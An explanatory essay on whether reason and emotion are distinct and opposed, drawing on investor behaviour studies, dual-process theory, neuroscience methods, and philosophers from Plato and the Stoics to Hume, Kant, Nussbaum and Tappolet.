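# Reason versus emotion: what philosophy, neuroscience and the study of decisions say about the division

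## What is claimed when reason is opposed to emotion

People who oppose reason to emotion claim that we reach decisions in two ways, by thinking and by feeling, and that the two often conflict. Philosophers have discussed this idea since Plato, and psychologists, neuroscientists and economists now study it with experiments, brain scans and records of what people do. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, thinkers in the past mostly studied emotions to understand the threat they might pose, while recent writers view them more favorably. Some scientists go further and call the opposition a myth.

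An investor bought shares at £60 that now trade at £40. She suspects she should sell but cannot bring herself to do it, and she describes this as a struggle between reason and emotion. Economists call the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen the disposition effect. In a 2023 article from the University of Florida, the finance scholar Baolian Wang attributes it to the pain of selling at a loss. The habit costs American investors money because past winners continue to outperform past losers and selling winners brings a tax bill.

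Richards, Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2018), in *Is the disposition effect related to investors' reliance on System 1*, studied the tendency to sell winning shares more readily than losing ones. They matched 19,888 transactions made by 282 customers of a British brokerage from 2006 to 2009 with a questionnaire on how much each investor relied on intuition and on analysis, and how they handled their feelings. One measure of the bias was the natural logarithm of the ratio between an investor's daily rate of selling shares held at a gain and the daily rate for shares held at a loss. It averaged 0.59, so a typical investor sold winners at about 1.8 times the daily rate of losers. Investors who relied more on intuition showed more of the bias. Those who habitually used reappraisal, reinterpreting a situation to change how they felt about it, showed less. Neither reliance on analysis nor hiding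 one's feelings made a detectable difference.

This fits the investor's account of herself only loosely. If reason corrects emotion, the heavier users of analysis should have shown less of the bias. Instead, better trading was associated with a habit of using thought to change feelings. The researchers also did not measure what anyone felt while trading, and only about one in fifteen of the customers they approached ended up in the sample. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2012), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize Their Losses*, raise a more basic doubt about whether emotion explains the bias. They found that over short holding periods investors are more likely to sell big losers than small ones, and that there is little sign that selling jumps once a share moves from loss into profit. A simple wish to avoid the pain of a loss would predict otherwise. The investor may be holding on because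 she mistakenly believes the price will recover, not because of an emotion.

### Five separate claims

People who oppose reason to emotion, or who attack the opposition, are usually making several of the following claims at once.

| Claim | What it asserts | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds | Reason and emotion are two kinds of mental process | Definitions; experiments in which one changes and the other does not |
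| Brain | They run on separate brain systems | Brain damage, scans and recordings |
| Conflict | They typically oppose each other | How often, and when, they favour different actions |
| Authority | Reason should rule | Arguments about value; evidence on which gives better results |
| Cultural origin | The division is a product of particular cultures | Texts, languages and ethnography |

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, covered nearly all of them in one answer of an interview that The American Prospect republished. Barrett described a popular story in which a rational cortex controls an inner lizard and a system for emotion that lie beneath it, traced the story to Plato, called it one of the West's most cherished myths, and concluded, "Your brain is not a battleground for rationality and emotion." The layers correspond to the brain claim, the battleground to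 the conflict claim, the controlling cortex to the authority claim, and Plato to the claim about cultural origin. Barrett argues mainly that feeling accompanies every moment of life, so rationality cannot be the absence of feeling. This is a good reply to anyone who defines reason as feeling nothing, but a much weaker one to the kinds claim, since breathing also accompanies every moment of thought and is not thinking.

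Emotion and reason could be different kinds of mental process even if they do not occupy separate parts of the brain. *The neurobiology of emotion–cognition interactions* notes that people tend to experience emotion and cognition as fundamentally different, because emotion comes with pleasure, pain and bodily upset, which cognition often seems to lack. It also reports that theorists increasingly reject a categorical difference, partly because imaging shows that the two overlap in the brain. Overlap alone does not support that conclusion, since different activities can use the same parts, as typing and playing the piano use the same hands. Separation in the brain does not establish a difference in kind either, since the left and right halves of the visual field are processed on opposite sides of the brain but are not two kinds of seeing.

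Even if reason and emotion are different kinds of process, they need not conflict. The investor's fear for her savings may lead her to read the company's accounts. Conflict can also occur within each kind, since greed can oppose fear and one argument can oppose another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) lists it as a point of broad agreement that emotions are no longer considered structurally opposed to reason, and adds that researchers still debate when emotions are irrational. A person can therefore reject the claim that reason and emotion generally conflict and still think that this investor's dread is interfering with her reasoning.

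The authority claim is about what ought to happen, so no description of the mind or brain can settle it alone. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) quotes the best-known dissenter, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who distinguished reason from the passions and held that reason ought to serve them.

An idea that arose in one culture can be true everywhere. Germ theory took shape in nineteenth-century European laboratories, but germs had infected people elsewhere long before. An idea can also be false even though people in many cultures believe it, as they once believed that the Sun circles the Earth. In the interview, however, Barrett separates physical reality from social reality, meaning things such as money and national borders that exist because people agree that they do. If the line between reason and emotion were like a border, its history would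 matter a great deal to its truth. Evidence that a culture teaches the division does not show whether the line belongs to physical or social reality.

### Emotion, affect, mood, reasoning and instinct

There is no agreed definition of emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker's fear includes an evaluation (the bear is dangerous), a bodily change (a faster heartbeat), an unpleasant feeling, a facial expression, a tendency to flee and a narrowing of attention. Theorists disagree about which of these parts are essential, and theories that treat the feeling, the evaluation or the motive as the essential part all face counterexamples.

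Ortony (2025), in *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*, proposes that an emotion must be about something, matter to the person, feel good or bad, be conscious and be impossible to suppress. Ortony leaves out bodily changes because many mild emotions occur without them. According to the encyclopedia, most theorists do not require emotions to be conscious. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, instead defines emotions in terms of learning, as the states that arise when a creature receives, or fails to receive, a reward or punisher that it acts to obtain or avoid.

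The choice of definition matters because it can decide the kinds claim in advance. If emotions contain evaluations, the investor's dread already includes something like a judgement, and so falls partly on the side of reasoning. If emotions are bare feelings, they are clearly distinct from reasoning, but then it is hard to see how anyone could justify one, as people do when they cite an insult to explain their anger. The question stays open if an emotion is described more loosely, as an episode, such as fear or anger, that usually combines an evaluation of something, a bodily change, a feeling and a readiness to act.

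Affect is the broader family of states that feel good or bad, including moods. Unlike an emotion, a mood has no specific object. If the investor is dejected about these shares, that is an emotion. If everything looks bleak to him, he is in a dejected mood. Ortony points out that duration is a poor way to tell the two apart, since some moods pass in minutes and some emotions last for hours.

Reasoning is reaching a conclusion or a choice by working through considerations such as evidence, rules or the likely results of each option. Bad reasoning is still reasoning, as when an investor builds an elaborate but weak case for keeping her shares.

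Strictly, an instinct is an unlearned response that members of a species share, like flinching at a loud bang, but people also use the word for any quick hunch. Evans (2008), in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, describes automatic responses that come from innate modules (mechanisms specialised for particular jobs), from experience, and from goals that a person first adopted on reflection and then repeated until they became automatic. A veteran trader's "instinct" about a bad company is learned.

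### When an emotion counts as rational

Calling an emotion irrational can mean that it does not fit the evidence or that it does not serve the person's aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of emotions that meet only one of these standards. A customer without a receipt shouts at a blameless clerk and gets the money back, so the anger is useful although it is baseless. Someone in a burning house has every reason to be afraid, but panics, ignores the fireman's directions and runs into the one part of the house with no exit. An emotion can also fit the evidence when the evidence is misleading, as when a swimmer fears a lifelike, remote-controlled shark. The investor's dread may fit the news about the company and still serve her badly if it stops her from opening her account statements.

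The source of an emotion also matters. Lerner and colleagues distinguish integral emotion, which the decision itself causes, from incidental emotion, which carries over from something unrelated. When someone is choosing between investments, fear of losing money is integral, while fear about an upcoming speech is incidental. They treat integral emotion as a defensible input to a decision, though it can still mislead, as when someone afraid of flying drives instead, which is far more dangerous over the same distance. Incidental emotion has no bearing on the merits of the options, yet it may influence whole markets. They cite a finding that stock returns declined when a country's football team was knocked out of the World Cup. In *Emotion and Rationality*, a review of research from several disciplines, Pham reports that people often mistake incidental feelings for reactions to whatever they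 are judging.

### Fast and slow is a different contrast

According to dual-process theory, there are two types of thinking, one fast and automatic, the other slow and effortful. Many writers call them System 1 and System 2. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2", because "System" wrongly suggests that each type has a single location in the brain. They define Type 1 processes, without reference to speed, as autonomous and not needing working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processes do need working memory, and they make hypothetical thinking possible: a person supposes something, keeps the supposition apart from what she believes, and works out its consequences.

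In Evans and Stanovich's version of the theory, Type 1 processing supplies a default response, and Type 2 processing may then intervene. The investor's default is to hold, and she could intervene by supposing that she had £40 in cash and asking whether she would buy the share today. In the psychologist Steven Sloman's version, both types run in parallel and compete. Evans and Stanovich deny that errors always come from Type 1 processing or right answers always from Type 2. Their critics doubt that there are two types at all, rather than a continuum or a single process.

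The definition does not include emotion, but writers often add it. *Follow the heart or the head*, for instance, summarises dual-process models as holding that emotion is automatic and reason controlled, and Richards and colleagues describe System 1 as working through the emotion systems. Evans leaves emotion off the list of attributes but says that it would clearly belong with System 1. Evans and Stanovich's table, however, lists basic emotions with one system and complex emotions with the other, among the extra features that some theorists attach to the two systems.

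Whether thinking is fast or slow is a separate question from whether it is emotional. Seeing at a glance that £40 is less than £60 is fast and involves no emotion. Regret can keep the investor going over her decision for weeks, which is slow, effortful and emotional. Lerner and colleagues similarly note that sadness may arise quickly but can then prompt careful, systematic thought. Hurrying people in an experiment therefore limits how much they deliberate, but the experimenter needs separate evidence to show that they feel more.

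### Brain regions and ways of studying them

The simplified map that Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Doesn’t Think the Way You Think It Does* (2021) sketches, before questioning it, puts judgement in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and memory and emotion in the temporal lobes at the sides. Research on decisions needs a finer one:

- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes and is active when people value options. It overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes.
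- The amygdala is a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, involved in learning about threat and reward.
- The lateral prefrontal cortex is the outer part of the frontal lobes, active in working memory and deliberate control.

Research links both the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex to emotion and to decisions, which counts against labelling the first emotional and the second rational. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001), in *The Interplay of Emotion and Reason*, report that damage to the amygdala, or to the orbital and medial parts of the prefrontal cortex, impairs both emotion and decisions. *Does emotion regulation engage the same neural circuit as working memory* notes that the amygdala contributes to decision-making and the lateral prefrontal cortex to regulating emotion. The same paper also notes that, in one part of the frontal lobes, the peaks of activity for emotion regulation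 and for working memory are close together but do not coincide, so whether two processes share a region can depend on the spatial scale at which they are compared.

Studies of brain damage, such as Antonio Damasio's work on patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), compare people who have an injury with people who do not. If the patients lack an ability that the others have, the damaged tissue contributed something that the ability needs. But injuries seldom stop at anatomical borders, and they may cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area.

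Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind nerve activity by several seconds, in blocks of tissue a few millimetres across. A scan can show that a region becomes more active during a task, but not that the task depends on the region. The activity also does not reveal which mental process took place. Inferring fear from amygdala activity, for example, is a weak reverse inference because the amygdala has other functions too. In Big Think's *That is not how your brain works*, Barrett argues that studies with enough statistical power show activity in most of the brain.

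Electrodes record the firing of single neurons or small groups, millisecond by millisecond, but only where they are placed. Most such recordings come from animals. The human ones come largely from patients who have electrodes implanted for medical reasons, such as epilepsy surgery. To test for causation, researchers can also pass a current through an electrode and see whether behaviour changes.

Skin conductance rises when a person sweats slightly more, usually on the fingers or palm, a second or more after something arousing happens. It measures how strong a reaction is, but gives little indication of which emotion the person felt or whether it was pleasant. Richards and colleagues cite an experiment in which 40 people traded in a simulated market, and those with a stronger disposition effect had larger skin responses. They may have dreaded the losses or relished the gains, and it is impossible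 to know which from the skin measurement alone.

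## Philosophical arguments from inner conflict and about which should rule

Before neuroscience, philosophers arguing about reason and emotion relied mainly on the common experience of wanting to do something and refusing to do it at the same moment. Plato, the Stoics, Descartes and Hume each explained that experience differently, and not all of them did so by dividing reason from emotion.

### Plato's thirsty man

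In Book IV of the *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, 1930), Plato has Socrates ask whether we learn, get angry and want food with three different parts of the soul or with the whole soul each time. His argument for parts runs like this:

1. One thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object.
2. Wanting something and refusing it are opposites.
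3. Some people are thirsty and at the same time refuse to drink.
4. So whatever in them wants the drink is different from whatever refuses it.

Plato defends the opening principle against apparent exceptions. A man who stands still while moving his hands is not an exception, because one part of him is at rest and another is moving. A top spinning on one spot is at rest with respect to its axis and moving with respect to its circumference. Plato admits that the principle is a hypothesis, and that everything he derives from it fails if it is false.

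Plato's argument needs thirst to be a bare desire for drink, so he takes care to answer the objection that everybody desires good things and thirst is therefore a desire for good drink. If thirst included a judgement that the drink is good, a thirsty man who refuses to drink might only be weighing one judgement against another, and there would be no need for a second part of the soul. Plato attributes the refusal to calculation and the pull towards the drink to "affections and diseases", and he calls the two parts rational and appetitive.

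So far this is a division between reason and bodily appetite. Plato brings in anger with the story of Leontius, who saw corpses at the place of execution while walking up to Athens from its port. He wanted to look but was also disgusted. He struggled and covered his face, then ran up to the bodies and told his eyes to take their fill. Plato takes this as anger fighting appetite, and so adds a third part, spirit, with which we feel anger. He argues that spirit cannot be reason, because children are full of it from birth and animals have it too. But it normally sides with reason, as when a man who gives in to a desire is furious with himself. If the mind were divided only into reason and emotion, Leontius's anger at himself would count as emotion, even though it sided with reason against his desire.

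The parts of the soul also mix thinking and wanting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul*, reason in the *Republic* has desires of its own, such as the love of learning, and the lower parts have beliefs. The Plato scholar Hendrik Lorenz denies that appetite can work out means to an end. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, replies that it can, which would mean that Plato did not divide thinking from feeling. He points out that Plato calls appetite money-loving because money buys food, drink and sex. He adds that former smokers can work out an elaborate plan for getting cigarettes, and feel drawn to carry it out, while judging that it is best not to smoke.

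Plato's argument that opposed desires require a divided mind has a gap, which the historian of philosophy Richard Sorabji discusses in the Gifford Archives' *Emotional Conflict and the Divided Self*, drawing on an ancient author now known as Pseudo-Plutarch. Plato compares opposed desires to actual pushing and pulling. Nobody can push and pull the same point with the same fingertip at once, but one arm can be ready to do either. If opposed desires are more like states of readiness, one undivided mind can have both.

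Plato argues separately that reason should rule, because it is wise and looks ahead on behalf of the whole soul, while appetite is insatiable. A person could accept everything about the thirsty man and still reject this argument. The argument from conflict therefore gives some support to the kinds claim, with three kinds instead of two, and it supports the conflict claim only to the extent that people do sometimes refuse what they want. The authority claim depends on the calculating part being wise.

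### The Stoic single mind

Chrysippus took over the Stoic school in Athens in 230 BC. Only about 475 fragments of his treatises survive, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus*, so historians reconstruct his views from other writers. One of the main sources is an opponent, Plutarch, whose essay *On Moral Virtue* is available in English from Perseus.

On the theory these writers attribute to Chrysippus, an adult's mind has powers but no parts, and its powers are no more separate than the taste and smell of an apple. When something strikes a person as good or bad, she assents to that impression or withholds assent, and she has an impulse to act only if she assents. A passion is therefore a mistaken judgement that something good or bad is at hand and that it is appropriate to react. People who feel torn are switching between judgements too quickly to notice. The investor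 who cannot bring herself to sell her falling shares would be judging that selling is sensible, then that taking the loss would be terrible, then that selling is sensible again.

The Stoic view answers Plato's argument, because the thirsty man no longer wants and refuses at the same time. Plutarch objected that this contradicts experience, since a lover who reasons that he must restrain his love does not stop loving while he reasons. He compared the Stoic view to thinking that the hunter and the beast are one body that keeps changing from one into the other. He also pointed out that people can weigh two opinions without any inner struggle if no passion is involved. His appeal to experience is weaker than it looks, because the Stoics say the switching is too fast to notice. But if it is, introspection can't give them any evidence that it happens.

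Some recent scholars, including Gabriela Carone, think that a person in the *Republic* who gives in to desire has changed his mind about what is best. Leontius is a harder case for them because, as Sorabji observes, he curses his eyes as he looks at the corpses. Bobonich argues that Leontius never changes his mind. His anger, which belongs to spirit, opposes looking throughout. If his reason had decided in favor of looking, reason and spirit would have disagreed, and Plato would already have had his proof that they are distinct. But Plato goes on to look for that proof after telling the story.

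The Stoics also disagreed among themselves. Zeno, the school's founder, held that emotion involves disobeying one's own reason, and Chrysippus seemed to accept this, comparing people in the grip of emotion to runners going too fast to stop. Medea, who kills her children to punish her husband, says she understands how bad the deed is, so she is not simply mistaken. In *Seneca's Defence*, also in the Gifford Archives, Sorabji argues that the Roman Stoic Seneca reconciled the accounts of emotion as mistake and as disobedience by treating them as successive stages. An angry man first judges, wrongly, that revenge is appropriate because he has been injured. He then decides that he must have revenge whatever the consequences, and so abandons even the bad reasoning he started with. An earlier Stoic, Posidonius, had given up part of the theory and accepted that the mind has irrational capacities.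 Sorabji finds it hard to believe that every emotion involves an unnoticed oscillation, and thinks the Stoics could have avoided this claim by saying that one mind can hold two opposed judgements at once.

If Chrysippus was right, the kinds claim is false, and so is the conflict claim if it means a conflict between two kinds of process. The authority claim survives in an extreme form, because if passions are mistakes, the ideal is to be free of them. Plutarch defended a milder version, close to Aristotle's, in which reason moderates the passions and needs them to get anything done. He thought reason could rule without a struggle, and he ranked the temperate man, whose desires willingly go along with his reason, above the man who holds down a rebellious desire by force. Some modern philosophers have revived the idea that emotions are judgements, without concluding that we should be rid of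 them.

### Descartes on the soul and the body

René Descartes wrote *The Passions of the Soul* (1649; English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2010) after Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him for a definition of the passions. He agreed with the Stoics that the soul has no parts, but he did not think inner conflict was all in the soul. He wrote that we should attribute to the body whatever in us opposes our reason.

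Descartes held that the soul acts on the body mainly through the pineal gland, a small gland in the middle of the brain. In his account, "animal spirits", very fine, fast-moving particles of blood, flow around the gland and along the nerves. When someone sees a frightening animal, the spirits move the gland so that the soul feels fear, and they also run to the legs and prepare them for flight. The soul can push the gland the other way by an act of will. If the two pushes conflict, the stronger prevails, and Descartes thought the struggle between the higher and lower parts of the soul consisted only of this conflict. Marrama, in *Conflicts of the Soul and Mind-Body Interaction*, likewise reads him as locating these conflicts in the body.

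Descartes could then explain why we seem to want and not want the same thing. The will cannot switch fear off directly. A frightened soldier has to call up thoughts that counter it, such as that the danger is small or that defence is safer than flight. One thought may redirect the spirits for a moment and the next may not, so the soldier feels driven to flee and to stay almost at once. While his blood is still agitated, the most he can do is refuse to act on the fear, as an angry man can usually hold back a hand raised to strike.

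Descartes, whom Damasio later blamed for separating the mind from the body, thought the passions were useful because they dispose us to want what nature has marked as good for us, and to keep wanting it. In his view, the will of the weakest people follows whichever passion is present, so that fear of death and fear of disgrace pull them back and forth. Stronger people act on settled judgements about good and bad. He thought training could give anyone mastery of the passions, since people can train setters to stop at the sight of a partridge and run towards it at the sound of a gun.

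Descartes's physiology was wrong, and neither he nor anyone since has explained how an immaterial soul could push a gland. Without that soul, both pushes on the gland come from the brain, and the question is again whether they are two kinds of process or one. His account still leaves a version of the conflict claim, and an authority claim in which judgement commands useful passions. It does not support the brain claim, because in it the will has no brain system of its own and both sides push on the same gland.

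### Hume on what moves the will

David Hume thought all these writers had misdescribed the contest. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he set out to prove that reason alone can never motivate an action and can never oppose a passion. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, traces the view Hume was attacking to Book IV of the *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent advocates.

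Reason, in Hume's sense, works out abstract relations, as in mathematics, and discovers causes and effects. Neither kind of reasoning is enough by itself to make someone act. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Knowledge of causes affects our actions only if we care about the cause or the effect. If I want to avoid pain, learning that a stove is hot will affect what I do, but the impulse comes from my aversion to pain, and reasoning only directs it.

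He then argued that only a contrary impulse can resist a passion. Reason supplies no impulses, so it cannot resist one, and only another passion can. He also argued that a passion cannot contradict reason. Reason deals with ideas that represent things and can therefore be true or false, but a passion no more represents something than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

Hume therefore concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought that much of what we call reason is really calm passion, such as kindness to children or the general desire for our own good, which we mistake for reason because we barely feel it. When we credit someone with strength of mind, he thought, we mean that their calm passions prevail over their violent ones. Hume was therefore not advising people to do whatever they feel like. The investor's wish to be comfortable in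 old age is as much a passion as her dread of taking a loss, and he could consistently urge her to act on the wish.

Hume thought that reason can change our passions. If I long for a fruit and you convince me that it tastes bad, the longing stops. We can loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when we choose means that will not achieve our end, though strictly only the false judgement is unreasonable. But reason gives us no grounds to criticise an end that involves no such mistake. Hume's example was preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports that interpreters disagree about whether he believed that reason can direct us to take the means to our ends, or doubted that practical reason exists at all.

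The fruit example also weakens Hume's case. If reasoning can end a longing by correcting a belief, it can stop a passion without supplying a contrary impulse. Hume would answer that reason and the passion don't conflict here, since the passion gives way at once. That is fair, but reason still has a good deal of power over what we want. His argument that passions represent nothing is weaker still, because anger is normally directed at someone for something.

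Hume kept the claim that reason and passion are different kinds of thing. His argument depends on it, since he held that reason discovers what is true, passion moves us, and neither can do what the other does. The line is less sharp in his account of belief, and Radcliffe's *David Hume* mentions the common reading that Hume made even belief a function of feeling. He rejected the conflict claim because he thought the conflicts we feel are between passions. He also reversed the authority claim, so he and Plato could have agreed that reason and passion are different things and still disagreed completely about which serves which.

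### Can reasons produce desires?

Rationalists reply that Hume has the order of explanation backwards. Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), distinguished desires that come over us, like hunger, from desires that we acquire because we have seen a reason. If a man of thirty realises that he will be poor at seventy unless he saves, he starts to want to save. He would not save without that desire, but he may have it only because he recognised the reason. So the fact that a desire accompanies every action does not show that the desire started the action.

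A defender of Hume will say that the man already had a calm, standing desire for his own future good, and that reasoning only showed him that a savings account would serve it. The rationalist can ask what evidence there is for that desire besides his response to the reason. His behaviour can't easily settle the dispute, because both sides predict that he will save.

Hume's own account offers the rationalist some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that the belief that pleasure or pain is coming can itself produce desire or aversion. Scholars dispute whether this means that, for Hume, a belief can motivate without a prior desire. If it can, Hume and the rationalist disagree only about whether beliefs about anything other than pleasure and pain can too.

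Christine Korsgaard, in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), argued that Hume's conclusion depends on what he took reason to be. If reason only discovers truths and causes, it cannot set ends. But if there are rational principles about which ends to pursue, people will be moved by them to the extent that they are rational, and someone who is not moved shows only that people are sometimes irrational. Hume would first have to show that no such principles exist. Her argument does not prove that they do, so it leaves the authority claim open. It does not affect the kinds claim, since a desire produced by a reason is still different from the reasoning.

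### Kant on sympathy and duty

Immanuel Kant held in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that reason can move us by itself, through the thought that an action is our duty, and that only actions done from this motive have moral worth. His hardest case is a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy. Kant thought that such help is right and deserves praise and encouragement, but that it has no moral worth. He then imagined that the man loses all sympathy for others through his own grief, but makes himself help them anyway because he ought to. Kant thought that this action does have moral worth.

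The argument for acting from duty rather than sympathy is mainly about reliability. Sympathy leads to right action only when the circumstances happen to be favorable. Barbara Herman's "On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty" (1981) gives the example of someone who, out of sympathy, helps a stranger struggling late at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum. The stranger may well be a thief. A person who acts from duty is concerned with whether helping is right, so her motive does not lead to a good result merely by luck. She may also feel sympathy, which Herman argued does not reduce the worth of her action.

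Kant also wrote that respect for the moral law is a feeling, but one that we produce in ourselves through a concept of reason, unlike fear or liking. If he was right, Hume was wrong that reason can never give rise to a motive.

Kant was kinder to ordinary feeling in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he argued that we have an indirect duty to cultivate our compassion and should not avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or the places where we will find the poor. He thought nature gave us sympathy to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish. But the same book makes freedom from violent emotion a condition of virtue, so he still believed reason should rule.

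Many people find the earlier argument hard to accept when they imagine being the person helped out of duty. Michael Stocker, in "The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories" (1976), described a hospital patient who is touched by a friend's visit until he learns that the friend came only out of duty. A defender of Kant can reply that duty should serve as a background check that rules out wrong visits, while affection motivates the visit. Reason then keeps its authority, in the sense of a veto, but no longer has to supply the motive. Kant's case supports the authority claim and assumes the kinds claim. It does not need the conflict claim, since the grieving man has no feeling left that could oppose his duty.

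## Philosophical arguments about whether emotions answer to reasons

In ordinary life we treat emotions as open to criticism and defense, although Hume thought that a passion cannot, strictly, be unreasonable. We tell a friend that her fear of a house spider is unwarranted, and we defend our own anger as justified. We don't defend itches in this way. A mosquito bite explains an itch without justifying it, and a person who itches for no reason has not made a mistake. Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, traces the difference to what emotions are about. Fear of a dog is about the dog and is appropriate only if the dog is fearsome, whereas an itch is at most about the state of one's skin.

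This rules out the crudest version of the kinds claim, on which reasons govern thinking and have no influence on feeling. It does not show that emotions are a form of reasoning, because a belief can answer to evidence with hardly any reasoning, as when someone looks out of the window and believes that it is raining. A milder version of the kinds claim could still be true, in which emotions answer to reasons but not in the way that conclusions do. Whether it is true depends on what an emotion is, and philosophers have mainly proposed that it is a judgement, a perception or a feeling of bodily changes.

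### Emotions as judgements

Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum revived the Stoic view that emotions are judgements. On the simplest version, being angry with someone is judging that he has wronged you. In *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, Nussbaum argues for the view from her own experience. She was in Dublin when she learned that her mother's life was in danger after an operation. On the flight home she was frightened and hopeful by turns, and angry with the flight attendants for smiling as if everything were normal. She argues that she could not have known from her agitation alone whether she was feeling fear, grief or pity. It was fear because she saw her mother as precious and threatened, and it became grief when she saw her as lost. Her anger also depended on her beliefs, and it soon faded when she reflected that the attendants had meant no offence.

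Nussbaum concedes that these observations also fit a weaker theory, in which beliefs are only part of an emotion. Her stronger claim is hard to apply to animals. John Deigh, in Solomon's collection *Thinking about Feeling* (2004), points out that if emotions contain thoughts that only a sentence could express, then horses fleeing a burning stable feel no terror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person can judge that someone has wronged her and have no urge to do anything about it. Solomon answered that these judgements contain desires, such as the desire to flee, and Nussbaum answered that they include a wordless acceptance of how the world seems. Both answers defend the theory by broadening the meaning of "judgement", and if the meaning is broad enough, we learn little from the claim that emotions are judgements.

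The hardest problem for the theory is recalcitrant emotion, an emotion that persists although the person sincerely judges that nothing warrants it. The usual example is someone who believes flying is safe but is still afraid of it. If her fear is the judgement that flying is dangerous, she believes both that flying is dangerous and that it is safe. Nussbaum accepts this and replies that people can hold contradictory judgements.

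People can hold contradictory beliefs, but usually because they haven't noticed the contradiction. When we do notice one, we normally give up one of the beliefs or become unsure which is true. The nervous flyer knows that her fear conflicts with her belief that flying is safe, but she doesn't doubt that belief. She would happily put her children on the plane and bet money on its landing. The philosopher Bennett Helm, whom Tappolet quotes, argues that conflicts between emotion and judgement are too common and too easy to understand to count as incoherence. Nussbaum could reply that the fearful judgement is an unusual one that ignores evidence and has no effect on bets. But then it is hard to see how it differs from a mere appearance of danger, so the reply does not save her theory that emotions are judgements.

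Patricia Greenspan proposed that the flyer entertains the thought that the plane is dangerous without believing it. This removes the contradiction. But as Tappolet observes, there is nothing wrong with entertaining a false thought, so the proposal leaves it unclear why anyone would call the fear unwarranted.

### Emotions as perceptions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. Perceptual theorists think a nervous flyer is in a similar position, because in her fear flying looks dangerous to her even though she knows it isn't. Ronald de Sousa drew part of this comparison in 1987, when he wrote that emotions "temporarily mimic the informational encapsulation of perception", meaning that what we know has little influence on them while they last.

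Tappolet defends the full theory, which holds that fear is a perceptual experience of something as fearsome, and disgust a perceptual experience of something as disgusting. She argues by analogy with sensory experiences. Emotions and sensory experiences both feel like something, arise without our deciding to have them, and can be accurate or inaccurate, and both are usually responses to things around us. Both also come in degrees that match their objects, so intense fear suits a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow. Seeing a blue mountain does not require the concept of blue, and in the same way a sparrow can fear a cat without having the concept of the fearsome.

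Emotions differ from perceptions in obvious ways. We have no sense organ for danger, and we must see, remember or imagine a dog before we can fear it. Tappolet replies that we perceive the position of our own limbs without a dedicated organ, and she does not object if critics prefer to call emotions "quasi-perceptions".

A more serious difference between emotion and perception concerns rationality. People who see a stick half under water as bent, though they know it is straight, are not irrational. Most people think there is something irrational about the flyer who is afraid despite believing she is safe. *Navigating recalcitrant emotions* states the resulting dilemma: judgement theories make her as irrational as someone with contradictory beliefs, while perceptual theories make her no more irrational than someone looking at an illusion. Michael Brady argues that it makes sense to ask the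 flyer to change either her fear or her judgement, but not to ask someone to stop seeing equal lines as unequal.

Brady thinks this is because we have reasons for our emotions and not for our perceptions. A dog's sharp teeth and short temper are reasons to fear it, but nothing is a reason to see a poppy as blue. This difference affects how well emotions can support beliefs. "I can see it" is normally a good enough answer to someone who asks why you think the poppy is blue, but "I just admire her" is a poor answer to someone who asks why you think Sarah is admirable, because they will then ask why you admire her.

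Tappolet answers both points. She argues that we criticise emotions because we can retrain them, if slowly. Young rhesus monkeys come to fear snakes only after seeing other monkeys afraid of them, and people can change their fears through therapy or by moving to different surroundings, whereas these influences hardly change our eyesight. On reasons, she argues that values depend on ordinary features of things. Sharp teeth are a reason to fear a dog because they help make it fearsome, and the fear can still give some initial support to the belief that the dog is fearsome, as seeing does for beliefs about color.

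The reply about retraining explains why it is worth complaining about a fear, but not quite why the fear is irrational now. Milona, in *What Perceptualists Can Say About Reasons for Emotion* (2024), denies that such fears are always irrational. He imagines Adrian, who is terrified when he steps onto a glass walkway over a cliff, though he knows it is safe. Stepping off what looks like a cliff edge is normally fatal, so Adrian's fear is a sign that his emotions are working well, just as hearing a ventriloquist's puppet talk is a sign of good hearing. Beliefs are different, since anyone who knowingly believes something against decisive evidence is open to criticism. Milona concludes that a reason to be angry is a reason to do something that will make one angry, such as dwelling on a politician's lie, much as a reason to be at work this evening is a reason to go there.

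The glass walkway is a good case for Milona, but his own example of a basketball coach is harder for him. A player misses a shot, and the coach gets angry because he believes the player skipped practice out of indifference. The coach should know that the player was recovering from an injury. Milona can say that the mistake lies in the belief and not in the anger, but the anger is still unjustified because the belief is. Sensory experiences, as Tappolet acknowledges, do not rest on beliefs in this way. Brady's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that emotions are just like perceptions, but not against Tappolet's more modest claim that the two share many features.

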